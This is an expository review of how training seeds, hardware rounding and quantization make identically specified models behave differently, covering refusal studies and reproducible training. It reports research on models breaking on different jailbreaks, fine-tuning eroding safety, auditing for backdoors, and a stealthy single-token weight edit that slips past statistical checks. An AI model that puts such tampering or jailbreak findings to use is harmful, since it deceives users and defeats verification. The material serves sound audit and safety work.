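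Two of the ten models also had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted risk matches the actual frequency of disease) for the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration for the new one. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed predicted risk could therefore refer different patients depending on the seed. The experiment is good evidence that such differences exist, but it gives only a rough estimate of their size because it used ten models and 287 images from the new camera.

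The evidence from a skin-condition classifier is weaker. The researchers trained ten copies and compared their accuracy on patients with different skin types. Accuracy varied more within some groups than overall, but small groups produce noisier scores. When the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to estimate how much variation chance would cause, only one of the four groups varied clearly more than expected (p = 0.03), and the next lowest p-value was 0.29. If the four tests were independent, chance would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

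Their kidney experiment examined what models had learned to rely on when predicting acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The models used hospital records from a dataset of 703,782 patients, and those records reflect hospital routine as well as physiology. Staff usually measure creatinine, a sign of kidney function, in the morning, but they order extra measurements for patients who worry them. The researchers trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three network designs. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and the models' scores differed more from one another.

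The effect of the seed was clearest in two models with the same design but different seeds, one of which was far more sensitive to the altered records than the other. The alterations also reversed many of each model's decisions about who was at risk, and the two models' reversals mostly involved different patients or different times. Some of these reversals may have been reasonable, since kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contain some medical information. But a version trained without the time of day did equally well on the standard test.

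The 1,000 genetic risk scores for eye pressure are a related case, although they differed in their choice of genetic variants rather than in a seed. One score used the variants that a popular software tool would select. It did slightly better than most on British subjects but had no advantage on other subjects, so following standard practice when making an arbitrary choice didn't protect against poor transfer.

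### One hundred readers of the same sentences

The largest differences come from text classifiers. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights. They differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

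On the standard test, MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The stress test, HANS, contains sentence pairs that a model can't judge correctly by comparing words alone. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the nurse", although both sentences use the same words. On such pairs, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

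In the MNLI training data, a sentence usually follows from another that contains all its words. A model can therefore do equally well by checking for shared words or by using grammar. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later analysis of the same 100 models found that those that handled pairs with this overlap relatively well and those that failed occupied separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. Small changes in fine-tuning had sent the models toward different solutions.

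The models didn't differ this way on most of HANS. McCoy and colleagues found reasonably consistent results in five of its six main categories. Even in the sixth, none of the 100 models scored above 4% on passive sentences, so anyone who had tested one model on them could have predicted that the others would fail too.

The earlier 100 models shared their pretraining, but D'Amour and colleagues varied that stage too. They pretrained a larger BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, producing 100 models for each task. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences are, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90.

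The stress test for this task looked for associations between gender and occupation. It measured how much more similar a model rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, to the same sentence about a woman than to one about a man. It then compared these differences with the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation was about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. The second task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study of different types of pronoun model had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

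Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, especially in the pronoun task. Experiments that repeat only the fine-tuning can therefore miss part of the variation.

### Luck with the test set

Not every difference between seeds is a difference in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, showed that much of the variation on standard tests is sampling noise. Let $h$ be a trained model, $S$ a test set of $n$ examples, $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ the model's error on that set and $\mathrm{err}(h)$ its true error over the whole distribution. Then, on average over possible test sets,

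$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}_S(h))\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}(h)) + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}_{x,y}(h))\big],$$

where $\mathrm{err}_{x,y}(h)$ is 1 if the model gets example $x$ with label $y$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The first term on the right reflects real differences in quality. The other reflects luck with individual examples, and it shrinks as the test set grows.

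Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and split the test images into two halves. The copies that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other. Across all copies, accuracy on the full test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy, measured over all images of the same kind, was only 0.03 points. A developer who retrains many times and keeps the copy with the best score therefore gains almost nothing on new images of that kind. Fine-tuning a large version of BERT, a language model, was an exception, with differences in true accuracy of about two points even when the test data resembled the training data.

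True accuracy varied more between models when the test images differed from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 models, smaller relatives of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and used the formula to remove the sampling noise. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.03 points on the standard test images and 0.07 on ImageNet-V2, a new test set built to resemble the original. On three clearly shifted test sets, the standard deviation ranged from 0.18 to 0.26 and was largest for sketches.

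These measurements support the retraining design. They suggest that typical image models with almost equal held-out scores are about equally good on familiar inputs, so their differences on shifted inputs aren't just carried over from differences on familiar ones. They also show that the effect can be small. Two typical copies differ by about 0.3 points on sketches, compared with several points on pixelated images and tens of points on some sentence pairs.

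### When scores rise together

In other experiments, the held-out score closely predicted performance in a new setting. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbor methods to modern networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, using rescaled axes, and the points often fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variance for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years.

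A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose a classifier separates two round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with spread $\sigma$. In the new setting the centers are $\pm(\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread is $\gamma\sigma$. If a linear classifier has a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1, its old accuracy $a$ and new accuracy $a'$ satisfy

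$$\Phi^{-1}(a') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta^{\mathsf{T}}\Delta,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so the last term nearly vanishes and the old accuracy determines the new one. With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a model with an accuracy of 95% falls to about 88%, and one with 90% falls to about 82%. But if someone chooses $\Delta$ with the classifier in mind, the last term can be large. This is what happened in the random-feature network, where a shift aimed at one set of weights hardly affected another.

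Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. One was Camelyon17, in which models detect breast cancer in tissue images and are tested on images from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. The variation was still wide when the researchers averaged ten training runs for each type of model, so the seed can't explain all of it. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the pattern, and the line then explained only 44% of the variance.

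In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 models on satellite images whose region gave a misleading clue to the right label. They also corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, an extreme amount of noise. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, the usual relationship reversed, and higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on the new data. The usual relationship held when the labels were clean and, more weakly, when models didn't fit all the noisy labels.

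The strong correlations are compatible with the differences between seeds. The line describes the trend across a collection of models that range from poor to excellent, but copies of one model all have nearly the same held-out score. The line therefore predicts nearly the same accuracy in the new setting for all of them, and any real difference between them is a departure from it. Suppose accuracy in the new setting has a standard deviation of 10 points across a large collection, and the line explains 99% of the variance. The remaining 1% corresponds to a standard deviation of 1 point, which is enough for some copies with the same held-out score to differ by several points.

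How much retrained copies differ also depends on the kind of shift. The near-perfect fit on ImageNet-V2 agrees with Jordan's finding that they differ little there. HANS is closer to the case of a chosen direction, since its designers wrote it to expose particular shortcuts.

A developer choosing between classifiers that score 75% and 85% should usually prefer the one with 85%, even for use somewhere new. But the developer can't tell from the score how far accuracy will fall, because the slope and position of the line differ from one shift to another.

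### Larger vision models since 2025

Several recent experiments start from large pretrained vision models and repeat only the fine-tuning. In these experiments, the seed often matters less than the choice of pretrained model. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared the visual concepts that bird classifiers learned. Two models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds had an average similarity of about 0.89, while models with different kinds of pretraining averaged about 0.80.

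*VLA-Retain* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The researchers fine-tuned two such models for changed camera views, using three seeds each, and also measured performance under conditions that the tuning did not target. Under those conditions, one model lost 4.0, 5.0 and 7.1 percentage points and the other gained 1.9, 3.8 and 1.2, so for each model the seed changed the size of the side effect but not its direction.

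Even on standard test data, stability varies between models. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four pretrained chest X-ray models with three additional seeds. The standard deviation in AUC was at most 0.001 for two of them and 0.014 for the least stable, CheXWorld. CheXWorld scored 0.616 with the original seed but averaged 0.579 with the new ones. These experiments used two to four seeds per model. They also kept the pretraining fixed, so they would have missed any variation from pretraining.

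Much larger differences appear in provable robustness, the share of test images that a verification program can certify against small changes. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and worst. For comparison, it cites an earlier study of 50 ResNet-50 models whose ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1%. Luck with individual images doesn't explain the whole difference between seeds, because those that did well on one test set also tended to do well on another, though much more reliably in one comparison than in the other.

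### Why a signed model's siblings matter

A signed model's weights are fixed, and anyone who has them can test them directly. It may therefore seem irrelevant that other seeds would have produced different models.

The objection is right about direct tests. If a company has measured how its signed model handles swapped subjects and objects, the results of 99 other models trained the same way add little. But if the company has published only the training recipe and a held-out score of 84%, all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models fit that description. A customer can use a matching hash to confirm exactly which file they have, but not to learn whether it is the model that gets 0% of the swapped sentences right or the one that gets 66%.

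Nobody can work out from a recorded random seed how the model will treat a new sentence, and the seed may not even determine which model training produces. Jordan trained pairs of networks with the same seed but multiplied a single starting weight in one of them by 1.001. After long training, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Changing the numerical precision of the first training step had a similar effect.

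D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies only to the individual trained model, not to its architecture or training method. A company that retrains its model therefore has to repeat the test, even if the architecture and training method stay the same.

A company also has to test each important condition separately. Among Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet models, accuracy on sketches explained only 0.1% of the variance in accuracy on ObjectNet. A company that retrains a model many times and releases the copy that is best at recognizing sketches has no reason to expect that copy to be better than the others at recognizing objects in unusual positions.

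## Retraining experiments with language models

A provenance record can include the training recipe, the seed, and the exact order of the training documents. A reader might expect such a complete record to determine how the model behaves.

Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining is the expensive stage, so researchers seldom repeat it. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open language models, puts the cost of repeating its runs with 25 random seeds at about $10 million. Since 2025, several groups have repeated pretraining anyway, mostly with small models.

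### Equal losses, unequal generalization

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The models differed only in their seed. Their training data described an artificial world with 5,175 cities, each at a fixed position on a map. The data contained only geometric facts written as text, such as the distance between city 6400 and city 8995, and not the positions themselves. To predict such facts well, a model has to learn something like a map.

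Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state the angle between the line joining one pair and the line joining the other. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test of generalization mixed cities from both groups and accepted any answer within 10 degrees. A model could generalize to mixed groups if it had a single map of the world, but not if it had two badly aligned maps.

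The final pretraining losses (the prediction errors that training minimizes) all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park treat scores up to 0.205 as no real generalization, and 216 of the 278 models scored no higher than that. Only 15 reached 0.30. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the failures, because the median model was still right 89% of the time when all four cities came from the same group.

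Models with lower losses did somewhat better, but loss explained only 17% of the variance. The 27 models with the lowest losses included just two of the 15 best generalizers. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point in pretraining where each first reached a particular held-out loss, and accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the pretraining seed, which accounted for 74% of the variance when they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models with ten seeds each.

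They suspected that the difference lay in the models' internal maps, and they tested this by copying a map from one model to another. They chose a "teacher" that generalized well and a "recipient" that did not. They continued the recipient's pretraining with an extra penalty,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RD}}(\theta) = \lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}}) \rVert^2,$$

where $h_5(x;\theta)$ is the activity in the fifth of the network's six layers when a model with weights $\theta$ reads text $x$. The penalty pulls the recipient's internal representation of the cities toward the teacher's. They kept it in place while fine-tuning the recipient on the angle task.

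Two poor models improved to 0.28 and 0.27. For comparison, Yang and Park trained the same recipients to copy the teacher's outputs instead of its internal activity. The rate at which the recipients' most likely next token matched the teacher's rose from 81% to 83–84%, but their accuracy on mixed groups stayed at 0.07. So a recipient could behave more like a good model on familiar text without learning to generalize like one.

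This is strong evidence that the internal representation helped cause the difference, though copying it closed only part of the gap, as the teacher's own group of models scored at least 0.40. Yang and Park also did not find a measure of a pretrained model's representation that reliably identified the good models in advance.

They repeated part of the experiment with Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, which have ten public pretraining runs at each size. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts about which city a person lives in and which country contains that city. They then asked which country a person lives in, using people for whom the models had seen only the two separate facts. Accuracy across seeds ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at the smaller size and from 0.30 to 0.54 at the larger one. Both differences are far less than sevenfold.

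Copying a strong seed's representation raised the weakest 160-million-parameter model's score from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that held the model close to its own original representation raised the score only to 0.26. At the larger size, copying beat this control in 22 of 24 settings that used deep layers, but it added little or nothing with shallower layers. The copying result therefore holds for ordinary language models on at least one artificial task, though the size of the spread depends heavily on the task.

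### Which requests a model refuses

Refusal is closer to what users and regulators worry about. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether two pretraining runs on the same data lead to models that refuse the same harmful requests. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training.)

They started with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion parameters from DataDecide, a public collection with three seeds for each of 25 data recipes. They gave every model the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 finished models. Each model answered each of 3,212 harmful prompts 20 times. An automated judge determined how often the model failed to refuse each prompt.

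The researchers then compared these rates between pairs of models, prompt by prompt. With only 20 answers per prompt, chance would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly. They corrected for this with

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}},$$

where $r_{ab}$ is the measured correlation between models $a$ and $b$, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how consistent each model is from one set of answers to another. The correction is modest. In one set of pairs it raised an average correlation of 0.932 to 0.985.

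| What the two models share | Average over 25 data recipes | Main data recipe only |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Data, code and seed, in separate runs | not measured | 0.844 |
| Data and code, with different seeds | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Neither the data recipe nor the run | 0.779 | not applicable |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. Using only the models' patterns of refusal, Chang and colleagues could always pick out, from 75 candidates, the other model from the same pretraining run. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still succeeded 98% of the time.

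Much of the 0.8 correlation comes from behavior that nearly all the models share, such as refusing the plainest requests, so the differences are easier to see in individual prompts. When one model failed to refuse a prompt at least nine times in ten, the other model from the same pretraining run did so 75.0% of the time. A model from another run on the same data did so 60.9% of the time, and a model trained on different data did so 58.7% of the time.

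The automated judge often counted refusals as compliance. It put the average rate of non-refusal at 53%, while a correction based on human labels put it at 28%. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. Without the correction for chance, their labels gave an average correlation of 0.635 for models from the same run and 0.479 for models from different runs. This gap of 0.156 has a wide 95% interval, from 0.036 to 0.294, and is somewhat smaller than the gap of 0.203 that the judge's labels gave for the same answers. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

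The training data mattered much more for how often a model failed to refuse. It explained 49% of the variance in that rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. The 49% estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 12% to 70%, but someone who knows the data recipe probably does learn something useful about a model's overall tendency to refuse.

That knowledge is less useful for judging a single model. Chang and colleagues compared every pair of data recipes using one model from each. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the two models ranked in the opposite order from their recipes' six-model averages.

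The fine-tuning seed can also change the overall share of unsafe requests that a model fulfills, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on ordinary instruction data with no safety-related questions. They repeated each fine-tuning with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests.

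In the most extreme case, a Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, because the models' answers were sampled randomly. But fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case the researchers tried.

### The same seed, run twice

Reusing the seed did not remove the variation between pretraining runs when Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more with the original data and code. They checked that the starting weights matched the original's bit for bit and that the data came in the same order. The finished models' refusal patterns had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models from a single run.

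The researchers had to reconstruct the original settings from the code and used different hardware, which could have introduced hidden differences between their runs and the original. Such differences cannot explain why the two new runs, which shared their settings, software and type of hardware, correlated at only 0.851 with each other. Both runs' held-out loss and benchmark scores were well within the usual spread for this data recipe. Average benchmark accuracy was 58.1% and 57.8% for the new runs and 57.9% for the three published ones, so someone who checked only loss and benchmark scores would have judged the retraining a success.

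The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds the small numbers to 1.00 one at a time, it rounds the result back to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

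Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of units that work in parallel. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report for a large Chinese model, attributes most randomness in training hardware to the order in which such sums accumulate. With some common instructions, each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of finishing can change from run to run, so the last digits of the result can differ even when the program and the seed are the same.

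Training can magnify differences this small, as it did when Jordan changed a single starting weight. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing of such a change matters. They trained a network up to a chosen point, made two copies and slightly changed the weights of one. They then trained both copies with the same data order and no hardware randomness. Changing a single weight early in training reliably made the copies diverge.

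To measure the divergence, Kwok and colleagues blended the two finished sets of weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, in varying proportions. They calculated how far the loss $\ell$ of the blend rose above the corresponding average of the two networks' own losses:

$$\sup_{\alpha\in(0,1)} \big[\ell(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\big].$$

A high value means that the networks have settled in separate low-loss regions, with higher loss on the straight path between them. The same change had much less effect later in training, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models from a single pretraining run stayed similar after separate post-training. However, Kwok and colleagues found that stability varied greatly between fine-tuning tasks, and that additional pretraining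 sometimes made language models less stable.

It is also hard to attribute a run's result to one part of its seed. Chang and colleagues trained runs that shared only their starting weights, or only their data order, with another run. Sharing either one alone did not detectably raise the correlation. Yang and Park trained 90 new combinations of the starting weights and data orders of ten city models. A model's original score did not predict how its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how its data order would do with other starting weights. At least in these experiments, a provenance record therefore can't be used to identify particular starting weights as lucky.

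### Steady averages, changeable answers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found them largely alike. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and the models went through similar phases of learning at similar times. Only two of the 50 runs stood out as abnormal, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in training loss.

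The same study also compared individual answers, using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 for most of training. If two models chose evenly among four options, this would mean that they gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions. The steady averages therefore concealed a good deal of disagreement.

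Fine-tuning can produce the same pattern in a much more accurate model. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five random seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points. Two typical copies still gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions.

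Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose every training run gives the same answers to 800 questions on a 1,000-question test, and each run has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 200 right. The standard deviation of the total score is $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25}/1000$, or about 0.7 percentage points, but two runs will differ on about 100 questions, or 10% of the test. The scores stay close because each run's extra mistakes on some questions largely cancel its extra successes on others.

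This cancellation helps a user whose inputs are as varied as the test, but does little for one who keeps asking about the same few subjects. It also fails when many answers depend on the same internal feature. In Yang and Park's experiment, a poor map damaged a model's answers across every kind of mixed-group question, so even the average varied widely between seeds.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, showed where in ordinary text the seed matters most. For five seeds at each of the PolyPythias sizes, they compared the probabilities that models assigned to every possible next token. Their measure of agreement after a text $s$ is

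$$\mathrm{conv}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big],$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are models with different seeds and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Values closer to zero mean closer agreement.

At the start, all the models treated every token as about equally likely. They became more alike while they learned how common each token is, then diverged sharply as they began to use the surrounding text. The larger models slowly grew more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The models' predictions of the training text improved throughout, even while the models were diverging.

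At the end of training, the models agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they agreed less than they had before training. An average over ordinary text gives most weight to common tokens, but the rare ones probably matter more to someone with an unusual question.

Broad effects can persist across seeds while their size changes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that accuracy on a test involving a repeated name dips temporarily during training. The dip appeared in all nine runs of a 160-million-parameter model, but accuracy fell to 14.7% in one run and only to 36.3% in another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of a preliminary training stage on models with 3 billion parameters. In every broad category of tasks, the effect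 had the same direction across all three seeds, but on a grammar test it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

### What a complete record would add

For models trained in the usual way, a reader who has the provenance record and results from earlier runs of the same recipe can roughly estimate the next run's loss, its benchmark average and, less reliably, its overall refusal rate. The reader cannot predict from the record which particular requests the model will refuse, even if the record includes the seed.

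A stricter record can remove the rounding problem. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that ordinary software helps only to a limited extent, since the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used training library, is guaranteed only for one release on one platform. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can reproduce each training step exactly, even on a different kind of processor. To do this, they fixed the order of every sum, the rounding rules, the random draws and the order of the data.

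They also published the data, the code, regular snapshots and a hash for every step. An auditor can rerun a single step on consumer hardware and compare the result, and many auditors together can cover the whole run. Training this way cost about five times as much as with optimized standard software. That cost may fall, since *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic training software for a far larger model with minimal slowdown. However, repeatable results on one system are a weaker achievement than identical results on different kinds of hardware.

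With a record like this, the recipe and seed do determine the weights, so an auditor can establish that the developer used the declared data and did not add a backdoor through undisclosed examples. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not remove biases, but they go too far in maintaining that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. The auditor can be certain which documents went into the model, but still has to test the model to find out what it learned from them.

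### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones people use every day. The city models were tiny, the largest PolyPythias models have 410 million parameters, and Chang and colleagues' largest models have 1 billion. Leading models also receive far more pretraining and post-training. Chang and colleagues followed a post-training recipe but left out its final reinforcement-learning stages.

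Models trained with the same recipe may become more alike as they get larger. Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement recovered faster in larger models, which could mean the problem will shrink. The refusal experiments show no clear trend with size. The gap between same-run and different-run correlations was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Three sizes and one data recipe are too little evidence to predict what happens in models a hundred times larger.

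*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes the largest retraining experiment of this kind. It used ten 7-billion-parameter models, which differ only in the seed for their starting weights, to measure variation in benchmark scores. Training each model took about 15,000 hours of processor time on high-end A100 chips, according to Chang and colleagues. The model snapshots were still not public in 2025, according to van der Wal and colleagues, so outside researchers could not give the ten models the same safety training and compare what they refuse.

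## Measurements of how signed weights differ from the model users run

Even when a model's weights are final, several steps separate the downloaded file from a reply.

Before an open model can run on a laptop, the user, or more often a volunteer who shares the result, converts the maker's files to a format the laptop's software can read, then quantizes the weights so that they fit in memory. A compiler turns the software's source code into instructions for a particular kind of processor. When the user asks a question, the software computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, turns the logits into probabilities and picks a token. It then repeats the process with that token added to the text. A company that hosts the model for many customers also uses batching, processing several customers' requests at once to keep the hardware busy.

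Any of these steps can change the model's answers. Researchers have measured the changes by rebuilding quantized files from their inputs and by comparing running models' answers.

### Rebuilding quantized files

Liu and Tsai studied GGUF, a file format that many people use to run models on their own computers with llama.cpp. To make a 4-bit file, the quantizer divides the weights into small blocks, then stores a scale for each block and a whole-number code for each weight. Each weight is roughly its block's scale times its code. With a scale of 0.05, for example, the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.07 get the codes 6, −2 and 1, and the model runs with 0.30, −0.10 and 0.05. The quantizer searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, often giving some weights more importance than others based on calibration data from running the model on sample text.

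This search is sensitive to rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.45 − 1.78. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.78 − 1.78 = 0. Some processors can do both operations in one step and round only at the end, which gives 0.0035. Compilers differ in whether they combine the operations this way, which is called floating-point contraction. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference can determine which one the quantizer stores. In Liu and Tsai's tests with default settings, an Apple computer and an x86 Linux computer produced different files from the same weights for three of four quantization types.

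Rebuilding a published file exactly therefore requires knowing how its publisher compiled the quantizer. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that contained no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 contained enough information to rebuild the file bit for bit. The GGUF format has no field for the compiler, processor type or floating-point settings, and the model cards did not list them either, although 19 gave the llama.cpp release. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the repositories.

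The result of 0 out of 198 measures disclosure, not whether the files can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by the same publisher. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one file. After adding two settings that the cards omitted (whether to use floating-point contraction and which precision to use for each part of the model), they rebuilt seven of the eight files on the x86 machine and five on the Apple machine. Two of the Apple machine's three failures differed from the published files only in how they encoded blocks of zeros, so the weights had the same values. The file that failed on both machines came from an older release, which tailored the quantizer to the exact processor of the machine that compiled it.

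Turning contraction off made both machines produce identical files for all four quantization types in the earlier comparison. To check whether this portable setting harms the model, Liu and Tsai measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a difference of 0.06% that was too small to distinguish from zero. Two files can therefore have different hashes and behave almost identically, at least by this measure. The test compared two builds of the same 4-bit model, so it does not show how much quality the model lost when it was cut from 16 bits to four.

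Small differences in the bytes can still be harmful. Liu and Tsai also changed the weights for a single token, using edits too small for their statistical checks to distinguish from rounding. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. A verifier who dismisses every small mismatch as rounding would miss an attack like this, but could catch any change made during quantization if they were able to rebuild the file exactly.

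Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of everything they used, so that others can repeat the work and publish the results. Signing only the quantized file would not rule out tampering, because a dishonest quantizer could sign a tampered file. The list would have to identify the exact calibration data. When Liu and Tsai recalculated that data from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new data changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays of weights. They did reproduce the converted 16-bit file exactly in the one repository where they tested conversion.

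*Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a tool that runs on the user's own machine, checks a model file's size and hash before starting llama.cpp, and then records the version and settings.

### How the order of additions can change a word

Rounding matters again when the model runs. Many language models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078, between 1 and 2. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers:

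$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \;\to\; 1.0078, \qquad (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \;\to\; 1.$$

Only together are the two small numbers large enough to round the total up.

Suppose a model's logit for "tea" is this sum and its logit for "coffee" is exactly 1. If the computer adds the small numbers first, "tea" has the higher logit. In the other order the two words tie, and a common rule is to choose whichever token comes first in the vocabulary, which might be "coffee". "Coffee" then becomes part of the model's input, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

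Real logits are often larger, and bfloat16 is coarser there. Between 16 and 32, neighboring values are 0.125 apart. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, traced one divergence to the 280th step of an answer, where a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5 and reversed the order of the two leading tokens. Yuan and colleagues found a similar case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

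$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{\,z_i - z_j}.$$

The lead of "know" in the first run corresponds to a difference of 0.125, a single step for logits of this size.

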